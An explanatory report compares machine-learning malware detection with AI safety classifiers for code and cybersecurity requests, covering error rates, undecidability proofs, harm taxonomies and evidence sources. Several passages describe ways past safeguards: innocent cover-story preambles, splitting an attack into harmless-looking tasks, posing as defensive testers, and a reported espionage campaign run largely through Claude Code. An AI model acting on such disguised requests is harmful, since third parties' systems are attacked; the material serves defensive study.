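# Judging harmful intent in code requests: lessons from machine-learning malware detection

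## How malware scanners and AI safety classifiers work

Malware is software that damages a computer, breaks its security or takes information without the owner's permission. Antivirus scanners check the files that reach a computer for malware, ideally before any of it runs. Companies that offer AI models now have a related job, because some users who ask the models for code or computer-security help want it for an attack. To catch such cases, the companies run safety classifiers, automated systems separate from the main model that judge requests, outputs or actions and can block them.

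Malware scanners and AI safety classifiers face several of the same difficulties. Much security code is dual-use, meaning it is useful to both attackers and defenders. Harmful cases are often a small minority. Attackers change their methods once a detector starts to catch them, and a detector trained on old cases slowly goes out of date. Antivirus companies have dealt with these problems for decades, and academic researchers have published measurements of much of this. Much less has been published about AI safety classifiers.

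### How a scanner reaches a verdict

The oldest method is the signature. An analyst takes apart a known piece of malware and picks out a string of text or bytes that, as far as anyone knows, occurs in no legitimate program. The scanner then searches every file for that string. Signatures seldom flag harmless files, because analysts choose them to avoid doing so. They do little against malware that nobody has analysed yet, so customers stay exposed to it until the vendor writes a signature and sends it out.

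Hand-written rules, which the industry calls heuristics, describe suspicious traits instead of one particular program. An expert might write a rule that flags any program that tries to alter other programs on the disk. Such a rule can catch new malware, but it takes experts time to write and will also flag some legitimate software that has the same trait.

To build a learned model, developers collect many files already labelled malicious or clean, reduce each to a list of measurable features, and use an algorithm to find which features go with which label, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Schultz, Eskin and colleagues did this in *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001), using as features the system functions a program calls, the readable text inside it, and its raw byte sequences. One of their models counted how often each piece of text appeared in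 malicious and clean files. In their sample rules, the word "windows" favoured a clean program by 45 to 2, and the string "*.COM" favoured a malicious one by 11 to 1. The model combined the evidence from many such strings to classify the whole file.

All of these methods can examine a file without running it, which is called static detection. Dynamic detection runs the program and watches what it does. Anderson and Roth (2018) note in *EMBER* that static detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can always tell from the file alone whether it is malicious. Vendors use it anyway because it can stop a malicious file before it runs.

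Commercial products mix these methods. VirusTotal, an online service, scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports that these products variously use signatures to detect known threats, and heuristics and machine learning to detect new or altered ones.

### From signatures to learned models

The volume of new malware was the main reason for turning to machine learning. Schultz and colleagues put the number of new malicious programs at eight to ten a day. AV-TEST's *Malware* page now puts it at over 450,000, including "potentially unwanted" applications. The Daily Star's *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025* reports that Kaspersky, an antivirus company, detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day that year, 7% more than in 2024. These counts are not directly comparable, but no team of analysts could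 take apart files at anything near the more recent rates.

Most of the new files are variations on old ones. The patent *Polymorphic virus detection module* concerns viruses that infect each new file with a mutated version of themselves, so a signature taken from one copy may not match the next. Joyce and colleagues gathered about 1.6 million malicious files over 64 weeks ending in December 2024, and 12 malware families accounted for 34% of them. A model that has learned the common features of a malware family has a fair chance of recognising the next member without a new signature. Joyce and colleagues found that detection got worse on families that were not in the model's training data.

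Before 2001, researchers at IBM had trained a neural network to detect boot-sector viruses, which infect the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. The network caught 80–85% of unknown examples and flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones, but boot-sector viruses made up only about 5% of malware. Schultz and colleagues trained detectors for Windows and MS-DOS programs in general. Their best models caught about 97% of the malicious files left out of training, compared with 34% for a signature scanner. They built that scanner themselves because the commercial one already had a signature for every file in the collection. The comparison is therefore some evidence about signatures as a method, but little evidence about the products then on sale.

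For more than a decade afterward, a shortage of shared data held the research back. Anderson and Roth explain that copyright law prevents researchers from sharing most clean programs, VirusTotal prohibits resharing, and even a trained analyst may need a long time to decide whether a file is malicious. A Microsoft competition in 2015 released about 20,000 malicious samples but no clean ones. In 2018 Anderson and Roth got around the problem by publishing measurements taken from 1.1 million Windows files instead of the files themselves. A larger collection, SOREL-20M, followed in 2020 with 20 million files, and EMBER2024 added 3.2 million newer files in six formats.

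A standard model trained on the first year of EMBER2024 data caught 94.48% of the malware from the following 12 weeks, at a setting that flagged 1% of the clean files. Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first, and their models did poorly on these too.

### The vocabulary of errors

Understanding figures like these requires a few terms that apply to both scanners and safety classifiers. The counts below come from the text-based model of Schultz and colleagues.

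| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 3,176 | 89 | 3,265 |
| Clean files | 41 | 960 | 1,001 |

The 41 clean files that the model flagged are false alarms, also known as false positives. The false-alarm rate is their share of all clean files, 41 out of 1,001, or 4.1%. The 89 malicious files that it passed are misses, or false negatives, and the miss rate is 89 out of 3,265, or 2.7%. Recall is the share of malicious files that the model flagged: 97.3%, which is one minus the miss rate. (The rates that Schultz and colleagues print differ from these by a few tenths of a point.)

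Precision is the share of flagged files that were actually malicious, here 3,176 out of 3,217, or 98.7%. It was this high in large part because the collection had few clean files to flag by mistake. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are harmful, was 76.5%. With a lower base rate, the same model would have lower precision, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

The base rate of malware varies a lot by setting. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) use 10% as a rough average for Android apps, based on estimates from 6% to about 16%, but note that malware is the majority in some data on software downloads. They argue that published scores overstate how well detectors perform in use, both because studies use an unrealistic mix of malicious and clean files and because they train detectors on files newer than those in the test.

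The last term is the threshold. Many detectors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above the threshold. With a lower threshold, a detector catches more malware but raises more false alarms. Schultz and colleagues illustrate this with two uses of their framework. A high-security site might accept false alarms on 8.87% of clean files to catch 98.79% of new malware. The operator of a mail server, where false alarms would be a constant nuisance, might limit them to 0.39% of clean files and accept a detection rate of 65.62%.

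### Where a safety classifier sits

A safety classifier is usually a language model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the classifiers used with Claude, the company's main model, as other Claude models that staff have prompted or further trained for the purpose. Several can run at once, each detecting a different kind of harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a classifier called Safety Reasoner that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a case breaks it. Staff can change the policy faster than they could retrain a conventional classifier. But in some launches, this reasoning used up to 16% of the total computing power.

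The first check can examine the user's request. When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex (an AI system that runs commands and changes files to complete a software task), it added a monitor that checked users' prompts for attempts to generate malware, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). A second check can examine the model's output. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that check both, so they can still block an exchange that began with a harmless-looking request once the model begins to produce something dangerous.

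An agent's actions can also be judged. OpenAI runs a monitor that inspects GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions in real time, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, which may occur without a malicious user.

Finally, a company can review stored records afterwards. Speed matters less there, and Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers than it does in real time to look for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries to find accounts whose behaviour looks harmful only in aggregate.

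A block can take several forms. When a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In other cases the company has added instructions to steer the model's answer, or has warned or closed the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a help page for developers, describes a slower mechanism that temporarily cuts off access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers that have arranged for OpenAI to keep no data also face blocks on single requests, presumably because there is less to review later.

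A classifier block is different from a refusal by the main model. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, so a refusal is one of the model's own answers. A classifier is separate from the model and can block a request that the model would have answered. Users may not be able to tell which of the two stopped them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page warns approved security professionals to expect some "model refusals and classifier blocks" on work that the rules allow.

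Published results can cover a model's own refusals without covering the separate classifiers. OpenAI reported that the first Codex model refused 97% of malware requests in a synthetic test and 98% in a set written by its policy experts. Those figures measure the refusals the model was trained to give, and the document gives none for the separate malware monitor. OpenAI also tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with the production classifiers switched off, so those results cover only one of several safeguards. For biological risks, OpenAI deliberately trains refusals and classifiers separately. Two safeguards trained on the same examples would tend to make the same mistakes, so a jailbreak that got past one would be more likely to get past the other.

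### The two problems side by side

| | Malware scanner | Safety classifier for code requests |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | A finished file | A request, an output or an agent's action |
| Who supplies the harmful cases | Attackers, whose files vendors collect and exchange | Testers, past users and the developer, which can generate synthetic cases |
| What a block does | Keeps the file from running | Stops or redirects the answer, or suspends access |
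| Who bears a false alarm | The computer's owner and the maker of the flagged program | The user with legitimate work to do |
| Who bears a miss | The computer's owner | Often a third party whose systems the user attacks |

Antivirus companies get a steady supply of malware examples from attackers. The large vendors collect malware from their customers' machines and exchange files under sharing agreements. AI developers have published less about their sources, and most of it concerns refusals. To train the first Codex model to refuse malware work, OpenAI built a system that generated synthetic prompts, code snippets and computer environments. Anthropic has described one case involving a classifier. In June 2026, it trained a new one for Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the existing safeguards.

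The errors also affect different people. Someone who buys a scanner suffers from its misses and many of its false alarms, and can change products if the balance is wrong. A user of an AI model mostly notices the false alarms, while the victim of a miss may never have dealt with the developer. For this reason, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. The classifier it trained after the Amazon report flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

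Malware scanners and AI safety classifiers differ most in what they judge. A scanner judges a finished program. Its bytes are fixed, so other scanners can examine the same file, an analyst can run it in isolation, and anyone can check the verdict again later. Joyce and colleagues relied on this when they labelled their data, counting a file as clean only if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared.

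A request classifier has only a description of code that may not exist yet, so there is nothing to run. A request for a program that encrypts every file in a folder could come from someone writing a backup tool or planning extortion, and the two might word it identically. OpenAI made a similar point about Codex, warning that safeguards against malware could interfere with legitimate work that may use the same techniques, such as low-level kernel engineering (work on the core of an operating system).

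A safety classifier that checks the model's output is closer to a malware scanner than one that checks only the request, because it has some code to examine, though that code may be only a fragment. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who spread an attack over several sessions, accounts or tools, with each step permissible on its own. In that case, no single request or output contains the harmful program.

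## Deciding what counts as harmful

Someone has to decide which cases are harmful before anyone can count misses and false alarms. A computer virus is usually defined as a program that copies itself into other programs. Even with a definition this precise, no detector can be right about every program. Fred Cohen proved this in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), and a journal paper, *Computer Viruses* (1987), followed.

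### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen's argument starts by assuming that a perfect detector exists and ends in a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a detector can examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus.
2. A programmer can then write a new program that contains the detector and runs it on the new program's own code.
3. The programmer makes the new program do the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "virus", it infects nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects another program.
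4. Either answer is therefore wrong, so the perfect detector cannot exist.

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) derives the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. Evans takes any program, keeps it from changing real files, and adds a final step that infects something. The combined program is a virus only if the original finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem.

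The proof still allows a detector to be right about nearly all the programs people actually write. A detector could also avoid misses completely by flagging everything, or false alarms by flagging nothing. Evans adds that real computers have finite memory, which the proof ignores. In principle, one could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, but even a very small computer has far too many possible states for this to be practical.

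Cohen also noted that defenders can build a scanner to detect any particular virus, but that a virus writer who knows how a scanner works can get around it. Defenders might therefore accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number of viruses.

Cohen thought that detecting viruses by their behavior would run into similar trouble. Viruses use the same system services as other programs, so someone has to decide which uses are legitimate. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can compile a new version of itself. That makes it a virus by Cohen's definition, even though it is doing what its user wants.

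### Limits on filtering AI outputs

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied similar mathematics to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They used Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to almost any question about what a program does, to show that no filter can correctly judge every program a model might write. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, where outputs and memory are limited, but cite malware detection as evidence that the problem stays hard in practice.

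*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states that if a model can produce any text, a perfect output filter exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. An algorithm can do this for a ban on a list of phrases, but not for a ban on code that would do harm when run. A filter that blocked all such code would also have to block infinitely many harmless programs.

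*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that decides whether an AI-written program may run. If the rule forbids a certain action, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program, but no method can clear every safe program. One example program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, a statement about prime numbers that was still unproved in November 2026, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. Certifying this program as safe would require proving the conjecture.

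In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no filter much faster than the model itself can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They have a similar result for filtering outputs. They acknowledge that the models in their proof are artificial.

None of this predicts how often a real filter will be wrong. Amer and colleagues say that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the check, not from typical ones. That is only partly reassuring in computer security, because some people do build such programs.

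Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for rules about an output's meaning or effect, along with the kind of use and adversary that rate applies to. They also show that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly if it sees every action of a running program, can stop each one, and has a definite list of forbidden actions. Someone still has to write that list, and Cohen's compiler shows why that is difficult.

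### Software that is harmful only in some hands

The proofs assume a definition of harm. Antivirus companies have had to write their own and apply it to programs that some customers want and others do not. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements in web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker working as its owner intended, or part of a trade-off the user knowingly accepted.

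The companies dealt with such programs by adding classes between malware and clean software. *How Microsoft identifies malware and potentially unwanted applications* defines malware as code that compromises the user's security. Its list of malware types includes the "hacktool", a tool that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to a device. The definition of a hacktool depends on what the tool can do, not on who has it, so it covers both a criminal's copy and that of a penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its systems and find the weak points.

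Microsoft has a separate class for "unwanted software", which takes away the user's choice or control, such as by installing other programs without permission or hiding that it is running. A milder class, potentially unwanted applications, includes programs that display advertising or come bundled with unrelated software. Microsoft says these applications "aren't considered malware". It counts file-sharing and cryptocurrency-mining programs as potentially unwanted only for business customers, so a program that is acceptable on a home computer may be unwanted at work. When Microsoft does not recognise a program, it warns the user, who can still choose to run it.

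Other companies define these categories differently. F-Secure, in *How F-Secure classifies threats*, puts hacking tools in the potentially unwanted class. A company's criteria can also change. In 2013, Michael Johnson of the Microsoft Malware Protection Center explained that Microsoft had adopted a smaller set of criteria for unwanted software because it wanted to protect customers but not to "be the Internet-police".

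Some makers of flagged programs have gone to court. Zango gave people free access to videos and games if they installed its software and agreed to see ads. Kaspersky's scanner classified the software as adware, which it treated as a type of malware. Zango sued, complaining that the scanner made its programs unusable even for people who wanted them, while products such as McAfee and Norton showed a warning that users could ignore.

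In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Kaspersky. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies that provide tools for blocking material that they or their users consider obscene, violent or "otherwise objectionable", and the court held that makers of security software qualify. It added that an unhappy customer could uninstall the product and buy a less restrictive one. Zango had given up the argument that its software was not objectionable, so the court did not decide how much discretion a vendor has. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a vendor might use this immunity to block competitors.

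Enigma Software later accused Malwarebytes of doing that. The two companies had sold competing security products for eight years without flagging each other's. In late 2016, Malwarebytes extended its criteria for potentially unwanted programs to any program that users did not seem to like, and immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular products. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the immunity does not cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons. Malwarebytes said its reasons were legitimate, and the court let the suit go ahead without settling that question.

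The next dispute was about the words used to label software. *The fact/opinion divide* (2023), a legal blog post, reports that the Ninth Circuit treated "malicious" and "threat" as factual claims that a rival can sue over, but did not treat "potentially unwanted program" as one. The majority reasoned that a product either contains malicious files or does not. *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, objects that threats "lie on a spectrum".

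Malwarebytes then argued that a reasonable customer would not take the labels to mean malware, because it had published its definitions. According to *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024), the court disagreed, and Enigma alleged that it received hundreds of complaints from users who saw the labels. In June 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case. A vendor in the Ninth Circuit's territory therefore takes less legal risk by calling a disputed program potentially unwanted than by calling it malicious.

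AI developers can borrow the idea of graded classes, but not the way antivirus companies settle doubtful cases. Microsoft can warn about an unknown program and let the user decide, since the user's own computer is at risk. AI developers cannot rely on the user's decision in the same way, because the user may be the attacker.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic has published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should and should not block. The list sorts requests largely by whether the help would be more useful to attackers or to defenders.

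| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; writing or debugging malware; defence evasion | Block all |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing; writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
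| Benign | Debugging; installing security patches; malware reverse engineering | Allow |

The list covers only cybersecurity in a narrow sense. It excludes fraud without a technical attack, cheating in games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though separate classifiers block some of these.

Some closely related kinds of work are classified very differently. Malware reverse engineering, which means taking a malicious program apart to learn how it works, is benign. Defence evasion, which includes hiding code or activity from security products, is prohibited. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use evasion techniques too, but prohibits help with them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. An analyst who studies a piece of malware to learn how it avoids detection is doing benign work, even though the techniques being studied are ones Anthropic prohibits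 help with.

A classifier may not apply the distinction reliably. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt malware analysis, and advised professionals whose work is blocked to apply for verified access.

### Irregular's five dimensions

Linder, Segal and colleagues, mainly from the AI security company Irregular, propose rating each request on several scales instead of banning whole topics. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that the ratings should depend on what the request technically involves, regardless of the purpose the user gives.

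Linder and colleagues' main example concerns cloud storage. The user supplies login credentials and asks the model to search all the storage in an account for files whose names suggest they contain passwords or keys, copy those files to another location, and delete the past day's activity logs. Linder and colleagues gave three unnamed frontier models two versions of this request, with different preambles but identical actions. All three models refused one version and complied with the other.

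Security experts rated the requested actions on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the cloud-storage request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful: the model would do the core work of stealing the credentials |
| Offensive risk | The likelihood and severity of harm if the user is malicious | Medium: the stolen credentials could open other systems and lead to large losses |
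| Technical complexity | The expertise that the model's answer or action displays | Low to moderate: these are standard cloud operations |
| Defensive benefit | How much the result could improve the user's security | Limited: the actions may come up in rare audits or investigations, but are not inherently defensive |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often people with legitimate purposes make such a request | Low: defenders do not routinely search this broadly and then clear the logs |

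Because a preamble does not change the actions, both versions get the same five ratings. Linder and colleagues let each organisation decide how to act on the ratings, but they sketch three possible policies. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse both versions. They consider that policy too restrictive for general use. A more permissive organisation might allow both, but no policy based only on these ratings could refuse one and allow the other.

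Experts developed the dimensions by writing benign, dual-use and malicious requests and rating them, ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests that had identical ratings but that a reasonable policy might treat differently. Each such pair was a reason to add a dimension or change a definition, and the experts continued until they found no more obvious counterexamples.

The experts rated some requests differently even though a list of attack techniques would group them together. Two nearly identical requests, for example, were about making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Both match the same entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. The experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users. Many ordinary Windows programs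 start automatically, and antivirus software would probably detect one that should not.

Much still depends on judgement. The experts disagreed about whether one data-extraction task required one to three years of experience or more than three. Linder and colleagues describe the frequency ratings as highly subjective and suggest basing them on collected data instead. They also leave open how to produce the ratings automatically, which a classifier would have to do for every request.

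### Intent, content or uplift

Under these policies, developers judge a request by the user's intent, its technical content, or its uplift, meaning what the model's help adds to what the user could already do with other tools. Anthropic uses all three. It prohibits ransomware because of its content, blocks penetration testing because it cannot yet reliably tell who is asking, and treats searches for security flaws differently depending on uplift.

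Intent matters most when the actions are the same. A penetration tester and a criminal may use the same exploit against the same system, but only the tester has the owner's permission. Anthropic similarly says that legitimate and harmful cases in its high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

But a classifier often has only the user's word for this. The cloud-storage example shows how much a preamble can matter, and someone planning a theft has good reason to write an innocent one. A classifier that relies on stated intent will catch careless or candid attackers but miss those who lie, and it may also block honest users who describe their work badly. Verified access gives better evidence of intent, but it requires information from outside the request.

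A cover story cannot change the decision of a classifier that judges only the content of a request. The classifier gives the same answer to the same request, and a reviewer can check the decision without guessing at the user's motives. This works well for ransomware and other requests that have little defensive use, but badly for penetration testing, where a tester and a criminal can send the same request and the classifier must either help both or refuse both. An investigator with a good reason to collect exposed passwords from an employer's cloud storage would have the same problem.

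Judging a request by its content can also fail when an attacker splits a task into requests that each look harmless. Even the Irregular framework takes some account of intent. Linder and colleagues treat a request that legitimate users rarely make as a weak sign of malice, but note that many legitimate tasks are rare too.

The case for judging harm by uplift is that a refusal should accomplish something. If widely available tools can already find a security flaw, a model that refuses to find it does little to stop attackers and withholds help from the people who would fix it. Anthropic therefore wants Fable 5 to find such flaws, but tries to block it from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find.

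Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, its draft scale for rating jailbreaks would treat this as serious. If a jailbreak led a model to do the same thing today, the score for capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

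A developer therefore has to keep checking what other tools can do, and a decision can become outdated even if neither the request nor the model has changed. If several developers apply the standard, each can also cite the others' models as evidence that its own adds little. Uplift also depends on how much the user already knows. An answer that is useless to an expert may greatly help a novice, and Linder and colleagues note that a single request often does not reveal which of the two is asking.

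Serious harm does not always require expertise. The experts thought that the cloud-storage request required a few years' experience at most. A developer that measured uplift by expertise alone might decide that the model added little and allow the request, even though the model itself would be stealing the passwords.

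## Choosing the evidence: code, behaviour and identity

Antivirus companies look for evidence of harm in a file's contents, its behaviour when it runs, and its reputation, which is based on the file's origin, history and prevalence. AI developers have a rough counterpart of each. They can read the request and the code that the model writes, look back over a session or an account, or check who the user is.

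### What a file's contents reveal

Besides its instructions, a Windows program contains a header that the operating system uses to load it and a list of the outside functions it needs, such as those for opening files or connecting to a network. Its code and data sit in separate sections, and it usually includes some readable text, such as web addresses and error messages. The EMBER measurements that Anderson and Roth published give a static model information on all of these, along with statistics on how often each byte value occurs and how random the bytes look.

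Packing hides many of these traits. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the original in memory when the program starts. Until then, a static model has little to analyse beyond that routine and a block of random-looking data. The model can often detect that a file is packed, but this is weak evidence that it is malicious, because legitimate developers also pack their programs to make them smaller or harder to copy.

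Packing the same program again also produces a file with different bytes. In *CAMP*, Rajab, Ballard and colleagues at Google describe a February 2012 campaign that spread fake antivirus software, which locked users' computers until they paid a fee. The file on each of the attackers' sites changed about every ten minutes, and Google counted over 41,000 different files that behaved in much the same way. When the researchers sent one of these files to VirusTotal, only one of 40 antivirus products recognised it as malware.

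For an AI safety classifier, the content is the request and the model's reply. A request can leave out the important part even when the user isn't trying to hide it. Someone who asks for help with an error in one function may not mention what the rest of the program does. The generated code adds some evidence, though it may be only a fragment of the program. Content has the advantage of being available at once, before any harm occurs, and a classifier can read it without knowing anything about the user.

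### Running the program

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually a simulated one, where a security company can run a suspicious program safely. The company records which files the program changes, which other programs it starts and which servers it contacts. Packing is less of an obstacle in a sandbox because a packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything.

Sandboxes take more time and computing power than static checks. A static model can score a file in a fraction of a second, but a sandbox has to start a machine and then wait for something to happen. Google therefore ran its analysis in the background, and a result could arrive long after the user had downloaded the file. This delay mattered in the fake antivirus campaign, where half of the web domains were active for less than seven minutes. Google's analysis system fetched only a few of the files.

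Some malware also behaves differently under observation. It may look for signs of a sandbox and do nothing if it finds them, or wait for a certain date, a mouse click or a command from its operator. A program that does no visible harm in a test may therefore still do harm under other conditions.

Rajab and colleagues tested Google's analysis system, which combined sandbox runs with static features, on 2,200 files that VirusTotal had never seen. The system had labelled half of them malicious and half clean. They submitted the files to VirusTotal and gave the antivirus companies ten days to update their products. At least a fifth of the products then flagged 99% of the files labelled malicious, but also 12% of those labelled clean. Evasion explained some of these apparent misses, but Google had also set the system to avoid false alarms and to ignore adware, which made up many of the missed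 files.

The AI counterpart of a sandbox report is the history of a session or account, which shows what the user asked for before, what the model did and how the work developed. The company can still block a file after testing it in a sandbox. But a session history records real work, so part of an attack may already have happened by the time the history looks like one.

An AI developer has one advantage over a malware analyst. Malware can stay inactive in a sandbox and do its damage elsewhere, but an attacker who wants a model to do something has to ask for it, and the developer can see the request. The attacker can still divide the work among several accounts or use another company's model for the most revealing parts.

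A longer history can also produce more false alarms. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was rejecting even simple follow-up messages if the safeguards had flagged something earlier in the conversation. Security researchers had to restart their sessions. One of them, Tim Becker, had been trying to resume work on exploits, which Anthropic now intends to block for unverified users. The original block may therefore have been intended, but it also affected later messages that were harmless.

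### Signatures, prevalence and Google's CAMP

A reputation system asks where a file came from and who else has it. One source of evidence is code signing, which lets a computer check who published a program:

1. The publisher creates a secret private key and a matching public key.
2. A certificate authority, a company that vouches for identities, checks who the publisher is and issues a certificate that links the publisher's name to the public key.
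3. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the finished program, called a hash, and signs it with the private key.
4. The user's computer checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed the program since, the check fails.

A valid signature shows whose key signed the program and that the program has not changed since, but not that it is harmless. Many security products still treat signed programs more leniently. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras note in *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study of code signing on Windows, that antivirus products often skip scanning such programs altogether.

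Prevalence is another source of evidence. A file that millions of people have used for months is unlikely to be malware that nobody has noticed. Repacking a malicious file helps it get past a content check, but it also creates a new file that nobody has used, which lowers its reputation score.

Google used both kinds of evidence in CAMP, a system built into its Chrome browser to judge Windows programs that users chose to download. It worked as follows:

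1. The browser checked the download against a list of known malicious addresses and a list of trusted sites and signers. These lists, together with rules about file types, settled about 70% of downloads on the user's own computer.
2. For the rest, the browser sent Google a description of the download: its web address, the server it came from, the pages that had led to it, its size, its hash and any signature. It did not send the file.
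3. Google looked up its records for each of these. If Google had seen ten downloads from a server and six were malicious, the server's record was six out of ten.
4. A small set of rules compared the records with thresholds. A download that met any one rule triggered a warning.

Google chose simple rules over a more complicated learned model so that staff could work out why false alarms happened. The verdict could be benign, malicious or unknown, and the browser warned the user about malicious and unknown files. A file was unknown if Google had never analysed it, it had no trusted signature, and neither the file nor its site was popular.

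Rajab and colleagues evaluated CAMP from February to July 2012, when about 200 million people used it. Each day it received eight to ten million requests and flagged 200,000 to 300,000 of them. The false-alarm rate was about 1% for most of the period and rose to around 2% on three occasions. Overall accuracy at the end was 98.6%, but most downloads were harmless, so CAMP could score well just by passing them. In June 2012 its recall was only about 70%.

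Still, CAMP flagged many files that content scanners did not. The researchers ran four commercial antivirus products on about 8,400 files the same day CAMP flagged them. The best product flagged 25%, and all four together flagged less than 40%. False alarms by CAMP could explain some of the gap, though its measured false-alarm rate was low. The antivirus products also had no network access during the test, so they could not use any online reputation data of their own.

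Both results rely on Google's own analysis system to decide which files were malicious. If CAMP correctly flagged a file that the analysis system had missed, the evaluation counted it as a false alarm.

Reputation systems put new developers at a disadvantage. If a first-time developer puts an unsigned program on a small website, the program exactly fits CAMP's description of an unknown file. In Google's data, such files were usually bad. Of the sites that served them on one day, 74% no longer appeared in users' requests the next day, and Google suspected that their owners were moving to avoid blacklists. But an honest developer had no quick way to show that the program was an exception, because a site or signer had to go at least 90 days without any sign of malware to join the trusted list.

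AI developers cannot use prevalence in quite the same way. Millions of people may have the same file, but people word their requests differently, and a common request can still be part of an attack. The publisher's name on a certificate has a closer equivalent in the user's identity, which a developer can check once and then take into account in every later request.

### When one request is too little to judge

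In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

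The group's software divided the campaign into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The operators also posed as employees of cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs that real penetration testers use, so their presence in a session was weak evidence of harmful intent. A classifier that saw one task at a time would have had to recognise an attack from a request that an honest tester might also have made.

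The evidence was stronger over a longer period. At its busiest, the group made thousands of requests, several every second. Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but only after the group had launched its campaign. The company then spent ten days working out the full extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

Malware scanners face a similar problem when attackers deliver a program in stages. The first file may be a small downloader that fetches the next part only after it is running. A scanner that checks each file separately may let it through, because it contains little that is harmful in itself and many ordinary installers work the same way. A security product that monitors the whole computer is more likely to detect the attack, because it can record which program downloaded a file and which program later started it.

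An AI developer has more trouble connecting the stages of an attack than antivirus software does. Staged malware has to come together on the victim's computer, where one product can observe all of it. The requests in an AI-assisted attack can come from different sessions and accounts, and some may go to another developer's model. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. Staged malware also usually ends with a harmful program that a scanner can recognise, but an attack made up of ordinary testing tools may never include one.

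For this reason, a classifier may need to judge a whole session, an account or a group of linked accounts. Each step provides more evidence, but the decision comes later and the developer has to keep more user data. Mistakes also do more damage, because wrongly suspending an account can stop all of a person's work, whereas blocking a single request interrupts only one task.

### What agents do with evidence about the target

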